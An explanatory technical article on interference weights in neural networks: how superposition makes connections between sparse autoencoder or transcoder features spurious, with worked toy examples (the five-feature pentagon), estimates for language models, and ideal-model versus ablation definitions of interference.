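# Interference weights between features in sparse autoencoder and transcoder analyses

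## Features, superposition and the weights between features

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a small transformer. Its largest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next token. In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this connection can only make the model's predictions worse.

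An interference weight is a connection between two parts of a neural network that is irrelevant or harmful to what the network does, and that exists because the network stores more in its internal vectors than they can keep separate. Interference weights matter to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal parts. Some researchers hope to read a network's parameters roughly as a programmer reads source code, with one description that covers every input. A large interference weight makes such a reading misleading because it looks like any other connection in the parameters.

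### Features as directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that the model's layers then modify. The numbers inside a layer are its activations, and many of them belong to neurons, the simple units that make up the layer. Many neurons do not stand for a single recognisable thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

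Researchers therefore look for directions instead of neurons. A feature, in this usage, is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in its activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation vector as a weighted sum:

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and aᵢ is the feature's activation, which is zero when the property is absent. The usual example is that subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", which suggests that gender and royalty have their own directions. A feature can be a complicated function of the text, as long as the features combine linearly to form the vector. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of "feature" without committing firmly to any of them. In practice, the word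 usually means one of the sparsely active units that an algorithm extracts from the model, which together form a learned dictionary.

### Superposition

A space with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition means representing more than m features by letting their directions overlap. Overlap is measured by the dot product of two unit-length direction vectors, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, and negative if the angle between them is greater than 90 degrees.

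*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the mathematical result that the number of almost perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) state in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that among n directions in m dimensions, with n larger than m, at least one pair must overlap by at least √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))) in absolute value. For 4,096 directions in 256 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.06.

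Overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint activation of others. Elhage and colleagues showed when a network can tolerate this by training a tiny one to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When each feature was active on 5% of inputs, the five directions settled into a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while the others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81.

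Suppose only one feature is active, with strength 1. Projecting the vector onto each of the five directions gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. The network then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the −0.81s become zero. Subtracting 0.31 from every value before the ReLU sets the neighbours to zero as well. This leaves the active feature at 0.69, and the trained networks made up the loss by lengthening their vectors slightly.

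When two features 144 degrees apart are active together, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the subtraction reduces to zero. The inactive feature between them reads 0.62 and stays above zero, so the output omits both active features and includes an inactive one. Superposition therefore works only if such coincidences are rare. If features are active independently on 5% of inputs, a given pair is active together on 0.25%. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) states that the chance of two sparse features being active together scales with the square of their activity rate.

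Experiments by Elhage and colleagues support this. With twenty features and five dimensions, a network trained on densely active features represented only the five most important. As the features grew sparser, the network began to store extra ones in overlapping directions. A purely linear network never did this because it had no ReLU to filter out the interference. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger, sparser network, called the ideal model, in which every feature has its own dimension.

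It is less certain how far this carries over to large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls superposition in these models a hypothesis rather than an established fact. Liu and colleagues, however, report strong superposition in four families of open models. Tokens are almost certainly in superposition, because a vocabulary of more than fifty thousand has to fit into a few thousand dimensions at most. The more abstract features inside a model can't be counted in the same way, because there is no list of them.

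*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* argues that models use the angles between features to encode how the features are related, rather than keeping important features as perpendicular as they can. The evidence covers a fairly small set of semantic features for which human ratings were available. If the argument holds more widely, an overlap between two features is not in itself a sign of noise.

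### The residual stream and the logits

A transformer alternates two types of layer. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the vector at each token separately, by passing it through a wide row of neurons and back. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which has one vector per token, and later layers take their input from it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself.

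Many more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum. In the one-layer model of Turner and colleagues, it is the sum of a term directly from the current token and its position, a term from attention and a term from the MLP layer. This decomposition is exact because their model omits normalisation, a rescaling step found in most transformers.

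The direct path, from a token's embedding to the logits, can be interpreted in terms of how often one token follows another. A transformer with no layers could do no better than learn these frequencies, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack". In a model with layers, the direct path supplies whatever the other parts do not, so it will not match the frequencies exactly. Even so, a large positive weight towards a token that never comes next is hard to explain as something the model learned from its data.

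### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An observer of a network sees the vector x but not the features that make it up. Since x has fewer entries than there are features, recovering the feature activations from it would be impossible in general. It is feasible only because most of the activations are zero.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a few features at a time. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes the feature activations f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b), and the decoder reconstructs x as Df + c, where E and D are matrices and b and c are constant offsets. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total feature activation. The penalty pushes most features to zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on the activations of an MLP layer with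 512 neurons.

A transcoder has the same structure and a different target. It takes the vector that enters an MLP layer and learns to predict the vector that comes out. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output, z is the list of its feature activations, and λ sets how heavily density counts against it.

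The change of target affects the connections between features. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes the vector before an MLP layer and another describes the vector after it. All the layer's neurons lie between the two, and whether a given neuron responds depends on everything else in the input. The effect of an earlier feature on a later one therefore changes from text to text, and no single number describes it. A transcoder replaces those neurons. The nonlinearity is now inside each feature, where the feature's input has to exceed a threshold, and only additions and matrix multiplications lie between one feature's output and the next feature's input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes transcoder features as bridging over the MLP nonlinearity.

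This linearity applies only to a feature's input before the threshold, not to its final activation. Attention patterns also vary with the text, so researchers who want a fully linear account of one prompt hold those patterns fixed. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) inserts both sparse autoencoders and transcoders into a model, which makes the paths through the MLP layers and the attention outputs strictly linear.

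Transcoders are also approximations. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder, so transcoder features seem no less interpretable. Matching the original model's output is harder. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and writes to that layer's MLP output and all later ones. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy cases. A connection between two transcoder features therefore describes the replacement model, and it describes the original only to the extent that the replacement is faithful.

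### Virtual weights

Each transcoder feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector, or reading direction, determines how strongly the feature responds to what is in the residual stream. Its decoder vector, or writing direction, is what it adds to the stream when active. The virtual weight from an upstream feature s to a downstream feature t is

w(s → t) = eₜᵀ M dₛ

where dₛ is the writing direction of s, eₜ is the reading direction of t, and M is the product of the matrices along the path between them. If the path runs straight down the residual stream, M changes nothing and the weight is a plain dot product. If the path goes through an attention head, M is the matrix that the head applies to the information it moves. The formula also covers the ends of the network: a token's writing direction is its embedding, and a logit's reading direction is its row of the unembedding matrix. The weight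 from "IN" to "utions" is the dot product of two such vectors.

Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions, feature s writes along (1, 0), and feature t reads along (0.8, 0.6). The direct virtual weight from s to t is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, so if s is active with strength 2, it directly adds 1.6 to the input of t. A second path goes through a head whose matrix rotates vectors by a quarter turn. The head turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the weight along this path is 0.6.

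The number 0.8 is global because it depends only on the parameters and is the same for every text, while 1.6 is specific to one prompt. If s is inactive on a prompt, the contribution is zero, however large the weight. Along the path through the head, the contribution also depends on how strongly the head attends to the token where s is active. Attribution graphs use per-prompt measurements to map how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output.

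Dunefsky and colleagues imagine an experiment on a single input, which shows that a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate a later feature. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active without the later one responding. Answering these questions requires a description that holds across inputs, which the weights can provide. For a feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the feature's reading direction by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so they could infer, without looking at any text, that the feature responds to surnames that are mostly Polish.

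Virtual weights can mislead because every pair of features has one, even if the two are unrelated. In the two-dimensional example, a feature u that writes along (0.6, 0.8) and is never active on the same text as t would have a virtual weight to t of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, which is larger than the weight from s. Ranking the inputs of t by weight would put u first, although u never influences t on any real text. Ameisen and colleagues report that features in trained models can also have large virtual weights between them despite never being active together.

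*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) points out that many of the weights between features will reflect interference even if the features are correct. These weights describe real connections in the network, so they are not measurement errors. Feature quality is not an issue on the direct path in Turner and colleagues' model, because tokens and logits need no dictionary. With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, this path has about 16.8 million token-to-logit weights. They all come from two matrices that together hold about 2.1 million numbers, so training could not set each weight independently.

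## How superposition produces spurious weights

The connections outnumber the parameters, so they have to share parameters, and storing one connection changes the values of others. Chris Olah worked out the arithmetic in "Weight Superposition", a short research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. He called it preliminary thinking, but later work on interference weights builds on it.

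### Compressing the ideal weights

Let X and Y be two layers of the ideal model, in which every feature has its own dimension, and let W*ₖₗ be the weight from feature l in layer X to feature k in layer Y. Most of these weights are zero if each feature depends on only a few others. The real network has fewer dimensions, and many of its feature directions overlap. Let xₗ be the direction of feature l in layer X, and yₖ the direction of feature k in layer Y. Assume all directions have length 1.

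To store the connection from l to k, the network needs a matrix that turns xₗ into yₖ. The outer product yₖxₗᵀ is such a matrix: it takes the overlap between its input and xₗ, and outputs yₖ multiplied by that number. Adding one outer product per connection, scaled by its ideal weight, gives the compressed matrix:

W = Σ W*ₖₗ yₖxₗᵀ

Outputs are rows and inputs are columns throughout; Olah's own formula switches the two at this step. To read the virtual weight from feature j to feature i, an observer feeds in xⱼ and measures the result along yᵢ:

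yᵢᵀWxⱼ = Σ W*ₖₗ (yᵢ·yₖ)(xₗ·xⱼ)

In the term with k = i and l = j, both dot products are 1, which leaves W*ᵢⱼ, the intended weight. Every other term is leakage, which is the strength of some other connection multiplied by two dot products. If all the directions were perpendicular, the leakage would be zero.

Suppose the ideal model has only one connection, with a strength of 2, from a feature for French text to a feature for accented letters. In layer X, a chemistry feature overlaps the French one by 0.3. In layer Y, a baseball feature overlaps the accent one by 0.2. The weight from French to accents is still 2, but the overlaps produce three weights that the ideal model doesn't have: 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 from chemistry to accents, 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 from French to baseball, and 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12 from chemistry to baseball. Interference is strongest between connections that share a source or a target,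 because one of the two overlaps is then 1.

Olah's note also shows that weights are in superposition in the same sense as features. Each outer product is a direction in the space of matrices, and two directions overlap by (yᵢ·yₖ)(xⱼ·xₗ). With 4,096 features and 256 dimensions in each layer, 16.8 million directions, one for each virtual weight, have to fit into a matrix of 65,536 numbers. That is 256 virtual weights per number, compared with 16 features per dimension.

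### The pentagon as a circuit

The five-feature network from the previous section is small enough to list every virtual weight. Olah and colleagues point out that this kind of toy model can be viewed as a circuit. Since the network compresses its features and then recovers them, the ideal circuit is the identity: each feature connects only to its own output, with a weight of 1. No further matrix lies between compression and recovery, so the virtual weights are simply the overlaps between directions. With the features numbered around the pentagon, they are:

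| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| To 2 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
| To 3 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| To 4 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 |
| To 5 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 |

Only the five weights on the diagonal belong to the ideal circuit. Ten of the others are 0.309 and ten are −0.809.

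Olah's formula gives the same table multiplied by 2.5, because the intended connections leak into one another. Each diagonal weight receives 1 from its own connection and 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 1.5 from the other four. Olah may have meant this kind of effect when he wrote that weights, unlike features, appear capable of helpful "constructive interference". A network can correct the scale by dividing the whole matrix by 2.5, but the spurious weights stay the same size relative to the intended ones.

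Training does not remove the spurious weights because they cost very little. Elhage and colleagues derived the loss for inputs with a single active feature. For features that are equally important and active with strength 1, it is

Σᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖dᵢ‖² + b))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(dᵢ·dⱼ + b)²

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is the bias. The first sum is the error on the active feature, and the second is the leakage into inactive ones. With b = −0.309, none of the spurious weights adds anything to the second sum, and the remaining error is 5 × 0.309² = 0.48. A network that stored only two features, at right angles, and output zero for the other three would have an error of 3.

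The same bias works for a single active feature of any strength up to 1, since a feature of strength a leaks at most 0.309a. But the bias also erases any feature weaker than 0.309. To restore a feature of strength 1 in full, the network has to strengthen the bias and lengthen its direction vectors, which multiplies every virtual weight by 1.45. The spurious weights become 0.45 and −1.17, so the negative ones are larger in magnitude than the weight of 1 in the ideal circuit.

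The spurious 0.309 weights make no difference when their source is active alone, but they can when two features are active together. When features 1 and 3 are active, both disappear from the output and feature 2 appears in their place, as in the earlier example of two features 144 degrees apart. The 0.309 weights contribute to this error. When two neighbours such as features 1 and 2 are active, the weights between them correct for the bias. Each neighbour receives 1.309 and comes out at exactly 1 after the bias, while the other three features stay at zero.

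An adversary can also exploit these weights by choosing an input that triggers many of them at once. Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy models with small changes to the input, no larger than a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition set in, the models became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks is due to superposition.

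A different arrangement of the five directions wouldn't reduce the total leakage. The squares of the 20 spurious weights add up to 7.5, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that this is the minimum for five directions of length 1 in two dimensions. For n directions in m dimensions, the minimum is n(n − m)/m. The proof uses the eigenvalues of the table of overlaps. At most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero, and they add up to n because the table has n ones on its diagonal. The sum of the squares of all the entries in the table equals the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues, which is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, at n/m each. This gives n²/m, and subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves n(n − m)/m.

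### How many large weights to expect

In a language model, individual overlaps are much smaller than in the pentagon, but there are far more of them. The following calculation is idealised because it treats feature directions as random and independent, which they are not in a trained network.

The squared overlaps between a random direction in m dimensions and the m axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m. In 256 dimensions, the overlap between two random directions therefore has mean zero and standard deviation 1/16, or 0.0625. The overlaps are roughly normally distributed, so about 0.27% of them are more than three standard deviations from zero. With 4,096 features on each side, there are 16.8 million pairs, and about 45,000 of them have overlaps greater than 0.19 in absolute value. About a thousand exceed 0.25, and a handful exceed 0.31.

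If each downstream feature has about ten real inputs, there are about 41,000 real connections. A list of every weight above 0.19 in magnitude will therefore contain at least as many spurious connections as real ones, even if it includes every real connection. A simple cutoff would perfectly separate real connections from spurious ones if every real connection had a weight of 1, but no cutoff will if many real weights are around 0.2 or 0.3.

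That count applies to a path straight down the residual stream, where the virtual weights are plain overlaps. The leakage is greater when a matrix between the two layers has to store the connections. Suppose all 41,000 connections have a strength of 1 and the matrix is their plain sum, as in Olah's formula. Each virtual weight then includes leakage from all of them, and a typical contribution is 1/16 × 1/16 = 1/256. Random contributions partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of their number, which gives a typical leakage of √41,000/256, or about 0.8. Even connections of full strength would then be hard to pick out. In general, the typical leakage is roughly the square root of the ratio of connections to parameters in the matrix. Training may reduce it by finding weights that cancel some of the leakage.

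Assuming random directions is fairly safe for estimating the typical overlap. For 4,096 directions in 256 dimensions, the typical overlap can be no lower than the minimum given earlier, which is 0.0605 before rounding. Even a perfect arrangement would therefore reduce the random value of 0.0625 by only 3%. Liu and colleagues found that the mean squared overlaps in their trained toy models matched the theoretical minimum well for strongly represented features.

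The number of large overlaps is less certain. In a perfectly even arrangement, every overlap would be about 0.06 and none would reach 0.19. According to Liu and colleagues, arrangements of this kind can contain up to about m²/2 directions in m dimensions, or about 33,000 in 256 dimensions, so this limit does not rule out such an arrangement for 4,096 features. Training may also suppress the largest overlaps, since the interference weights seemed to have an upper limit when Olah and colleagues trained toy models fully on very sparse features.

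Correlations between features are another reason for caution. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that interference behaves like unstructured noise when features are sparse and weakly correlated, but that correlated features can overlap in non-random ways that reinforce the signal.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a trained transformer with these dimensions. The weights from the token "IN" to the logits are approximately normally distributed, as expected under the random picture. Their median magnitude is about a third of the maximum, whereas 4,096 draws from a normal distribution centred on zero would give a ratio of less than a fifth. Either the largest weights are less extreme than chance would produce, or the distribution is not centred on zero.

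### When two circuits share one weight

Olah's formula assumes that each connection adds an outer product to the weight matrix, and that this outer product is the same whatever else the network stores. Whether real networks work this way depends on how circuits share parameters.

Each feature in the pentagon has its own two stored parameters, which give its direction, and the spurious weights appear only after multiplication. For this reason, *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) describes the circuits in this type of toy model as not being in superposition. This is consistent with Olah and colleagues, who are describing the virtual weights. The 2025 paper argues that the circuits of real models are unlikely to be so separate, because this would limit how many could fit into a given set of parameters. It introduces a toy model that has to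 output linear combinations of its input features, so that the parameters of different circuits also overlap.

Olah and colleagues give an example in which the sharing is complete. Two features must each be doubled, but the network has only one dimension. It stores them in opposite directions, +1 and −1. If the first feature is active with strength a, the dimension holds a; if the second is active with that strength, it holds −a. A single weight of 2 turns these values into 2a and −2a. One output reads the positive side and the other reads the negative side, each through a ReLU, so the correct feature comes out doubled. Olah's formula gives a different weight:

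W = 2 × (1)(1) + 2 × (−1)(−1) = 4

With this weight, the network would quadruple each feature instead of doubling it.

Dividing by 2 would correct the result, just as dividing by 2.5 did for the pentagon, but the right correction depends on what else the network has to store. If the second feature never occurred, the formula would give 2, which is already right, so no fixed correction factor works in both cases. Adding the second circuit should leave the weight unchanged, because the weight that doubles the first feature also doubles the second.

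Olah and colleagues suggest that, apart from complications with signs, weights may sometimes combine more like a maximum than a sum. They acknowledge that the shared weight in their example could be treated as a single meaningful unit. They consider this less natural when features overlap only partly, because the circuits then share only part of a weight and need different values. Such cases require more dimensions and are harder to describe, so instead of working through one by hand, they refer to a toy model with a more complicated circuit. They have low confidence in all the note's claims, and the one-dimensional example shows that a sum can fail but not how often.

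### Recovering the ideal weights by compressed sensing

If superposition compresses a large sparse matrix into a small one, it might be possible to reverse the process. Compressed sensing methods recover a long list of numbers from a smaller number of measurements, provided that most of the numbers are zero. A standard method finds the list that fits the measurements and has the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have few nonzero entries. Here, the unknown numbers are the ideal weights W*, and the measurements are the entries of W.

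*Sketching Sparse Matrices* (2013) solves a problem of the same form outside the context of neural networks: recovering a sparse p × p matrix from the m × m matrix produced by multiplying it by known matrices on both sides. Recovery works if m is at least some constant times √s × log p, where s is the number of nonzero entries in the sparse matrix. If the matrix is only approximately sparse, the recovery error is proportional to its deviation from sparsity.

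For 41,000 connections among 4,096 features, √s × log p is about 1,700, while the example has only 256 dimensions. Recovery may still be possible, because the condition is sufficient rather than necessary and the constant matters. Elhage and colleagues cite a more general requirement of about k log(n/k) measurements, again up to a constant, to recover k nonzero entries out of n. This comes to about 250,000 measurements with ten inputs per feature and about 62,000 with two, while W has 65,536 entries. Recovery may therefore be feasible only if the ideal circuit is very sparse.

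The usual approach to recovering the unknown matrix stacks it into one long vector, which *Recovery of Sparse Matrices via Matrix Sketching* (2013) notes becomes computationally demanding as the matrix grows. For 4,096 features on each side, the matrix describing the measurements would have more than a trillion entries. The paper avoids building this measurement matrix by adapting a standard recovery algorithm to work directly on matrices.

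The pentagon's compressed matrix is the 2 × 2 identity, whose four entries are too few measurements to determine 25 unknown weights. Choosing the smallest total removes all 20 spurious weights but does not determine the other five, because different solutions reproduce the matrix exactly with the same total of 2. One gives each of the five features a weight of 0.4. Another gives one feature 0.894, its two neighbours 0.553 each and the remaining two features zero.

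These methods also require the map from W* to W to be linear, so Olah and colleagues doubt they will work. In the one-dimensional example, the measured weight is 2. The connection strengths in the smallest solutions add up to 2, while the ideal circuit has two connections of strength 2 each. Such a method might return one connection at full strength and miss the other, or return both at half strength. Methods that decompose a network's parameters into components that sum to the original parameters rely on a similar assumption.

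## What counts as an interference weight

If researchers could recover the ideal weights, they could subtract them from the observed weights to find the interference. Recovering them may not be possible for a real language model, so researchers also need a definition that doesn't depend on the ideal weights. Olah and colleagues offer a definition of each kind, and the two classify many individual weights differently.

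### The ideal-model and ablation definitions

The ideal-model definition splits every observed virtual weight into two parts:

observed weight = ideal weight + interference

If the observed weight from a French-text feature to an accented-letter feature is 2.3 and the ideal weight is 2, the interference is 0.3. Interference is an amount under this definition, so even a mostly functional weight can contain some.

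The ablation definition classifies each whole weight as either functional or interference. A researcher sets one virtual weight to zero, leaves everything else unchanged and measures the loss again. If the loss rises, the weight was helping and counts as functional. If the loss stays the same or falls, the weight was irrelevant or harmful and counts as interference.

Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply to a language model. In a toy model, the experimenter knows the ideal weights because they chose them. In a language model, someone would have to make every virtual weight a separate parameter and train the enlarged model on a large amount of text, in the hope that the interference disappears. A dictionary with ten million features has 100 trillion ordered pairs, and Olah and colleagues worry that billions of features may eventually be necessary. The ablation definition avoids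 storing all these weights at once, but it requires measuring the loss separately for each one, which may take even more computation. Either definition could still be practical for a small sample of weights in a large model, and the results could be used to check methods that need less computation.

Training the enlarged model might not produce the ideal weights anyway. Real dictionary features often have more than one meaning, so some interference weights slightly reduce the loss. If several matrices train at once, the features themselves may change, and the enlarged model may develop superposition of its own. Training may also add connections that the original model never had. Olah and colleagues suggest learning a mask instead, with a small penalty for each connection it keeps. This method is closer to the ablation definition because a mask can only keep or remove existing connections.

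*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses the ablation definition. Ablation needs only the trained model and its data, so the paper can classify individual weights without looking for a hidden difference between the model and an ideal one.

However, a rise or fall in the loss after ablation does not show why a weight exists. The one-layer model's training loss was still falling when training stopped, so further training might have corrected some of its harmful weights. The study attributes the "IN" to "utions" weight to superposition by arguing that the weight would have no reason to be large in an ideal model, where training could set each virtual weight directly. Ablation can therefore identify a harmful weight, but attributing that weight to superposition requires a further argument about what the model would have learned with more capacity.

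### Cases where the definitions disagree

The numbers in this table are invented to show how each definition treats four difficult cases.

| Case | Ideal weight | Observed weight | Ideal-model definition | Ablation definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression shrinks a functional weight | 1 | 0.7 | Interference of −0.3 | Functional |
| An accidental overlap happens to help | 0 | 0.3 | Interference of 0.3 | Functional |
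| The real model never learned a useful connection | 0.5 | 0 | Interference of −0.5 | Irrelevant, since removing it changes nothing |
| A weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others | 0.3 | 0.3 | No interference | Depends on the average effect |

Under the ideal-model definition, a connection missing from the real model counts as a large amount of interference. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that this is counterintuitive, although it follows from the definition. The missing connection is useful information for someone who wants to know what compression did to a circuit, but it doesn't help someone decide which of the model's connections to leave out of a description.

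A functional weight can also be too large. In the pentagon network, restoring features to full strength raised the intended weights from 1 to 1.45. The extra 0.45 exactly offsets the stronger bias, but it is interference under the ideal-model definition.

This definition also depends on how features are scaled. Doubling the length of a feature's writing direction and halving its activation leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but it doubles every virtual weight from that feature. Subtracting the ideal weights therefore makes sense only if both models use the same scale. Ablation avoids this problem because it removes the same contribution at any scale.

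Under the ablation definition, whether a weight counts as interference depends on the data. In the pentagon network, for example, the weight from feature 1 to feature 2 is 0.309, the bias is −0.309, and every active feature has strength 1. When features 1 and 2 are active, removing the weight lowers feature 2 from the correct value of 1 to 0.69. When features 1 and 3 are active, removing it lowers feature 2 from 0.31 to the correct value of zero. The weight therefore prevents a squared error of 0.095 on the first pair and causes an error of the same size on the second. Ignoring the rarer inputs with three or more active features, the weight is functional on balance if the first pair is more common and interference if the second is. If the pairs are equally common, the two effects cancel. The ideal-model definition classifies the weight as interference in every case, because the ideal circuit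 has no connection from feature 1 to feature 2.

In the one-layer transformer, ablating a typical weight raises the loss on some batches of text and lowers it on others, even when it clearly raises the loss on average. A weight that counts as functional can therefore still cause an error on a particular prompt.

### When overlap helps

Interference between features happens on a particular input, but under the ablation definition, whether a weight counts as an interference weight depends on its average effect across all inputs. Overlap between features can therefore cause interference on some inputs without producing an interference weight.

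*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* gives examples from real text. Each input to its network records which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. The network compresses this list into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs it. With wᵢ as the direction of word i, fᵢ as 1 or 0 depending on whether the word is present, and bᵢ as a bias, the reconstruction of word i is

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

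The first term comes from the word itself, and the sum comes from its overlaps with other words. Related words occur together, so the presence of some is evidence for others.

In a simplified version without the ReLU, overlaps can supply most of a word's reconstructed value. Suppose the word lists vary along no more directions than the network has dimensions. Once we subtract each word's average, the best network reconstructs every word perfectly, and the overlaps contribute exactly (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ to word i. If the word's direction wᵢ has a squared length of 0.3, the word supplies 30% of its own value and the other words supply the remaining 70%.

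This arrangement also needs smaller weights. Representing 10,000 words separately and filtering out the overlaps requires directions of about unit length, whose squared lengths total about 10,000, while relying on shared patterns in 1,000 dimensions requires a total of about 1,000. Networks were more likely to use the shared patterns when they had few dimensions or when training included weight decay, which penalises large weights.

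The trained network uses helpful overlap and filters out harmful overlap. For example, "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas" when both are present, but when all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, which avoids a false positive. The network reconstructs "Beatles" very poorly when no other word is present, but the surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81% of the held-out passages that contain it. When similar words appear without "Beatles", the bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal.

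The ideal circuit would copy each word to its own output, with no connection from "December" to "Christmas", so under the ideal-model definition the entire connection is interference. Ablation, however, would probably show that it is functional, because it improves the result even though it exists only because the network has too few dimensions. A large overlap between related features is therefore weak evidence of an interference weight, at least in a network this simple. The network reconstructs unordered word lists and uses the same directions for compression and reconstruction, which a language model need not do.

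### Other reasons a connection can mislead

A connection may look like interference because a feature has a second meaning. Suppose a dictionary feature responds to French text and to cricket scores, but a researcher has seen only the French examples. A large weight from this feature to "wicket" looks senseless because the researcher's label is incomplete, but the weight improves predictions on pages about cricket. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that its transcoder has several features with mixed meanings, and suggests that the model's four attention heads probably have mixed roles too.

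A dictionary can also produce the right output by a different method than the model uses. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLP layers. A Jacobian records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Two Jacobians whose entries are in the same proportions have a similarity of 1. In a layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between transcoder and MLP was about 0.3. Nearly all of it came from transcoder features that closely matched a single MLP neuron. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05.

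Many of those remaining features also depended on the transcoder's random starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in those values. Of about a million features in the largest transcoder, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder of the pair. A virtual weight between two unmatched features may mostly reflect one training run of the transcoder rather than the language model.

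The unmatched features may still be useful. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself 76% of the time, while single neurons almost never were. The Jacobian comparison also covers only small changes to the input. Even so, the fact that a feature has a clear meaning does not show that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues make the same point, and note that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

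Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a two-step computation as a single step, because their features can write directly to later layers. The resulting graph would connect the first feature directly to the last and omit the one in between. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two small cross-layer transcoders and found that features that relied more on writing to later layers matched individual neurons less closely. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

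Strange connections between features could come from dictionary errors instead of interference, but such errors cannot explain the connection from "IN" to "utions", because that path uses no dictionary. For other paths, training a second dictionary is a partial check. If both features reappear in the second dictionary, a connection that comes from the model's own weights should reappear too, although it may still be an interference weight.

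Attention adds another complication because one source can reach the same target by several paths. In the one-layer transformer, one transcoder feature responds mainly to newlines, but its largest positive weights on the direct path come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99. Their sum is almost constant and never exceeds about 30% of what the feature needs to become active. The direct-path weights alone would therefore give the false impression that the feature tracks position.

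Ablating one weight at a time would not reveal that the two paths offset each other. Removing a weight from either path leaves the other path's contribution without that offset, so each weight may appear important even if the pair has very little effect. Researchers have to add up the paths before they can tell what position contributes.

### Can researchers ignore interference weights?

Interference weights are real connections, so a description that leaves them out may predict the model's behaviour well on ordinary text but fail on unusual inputs.

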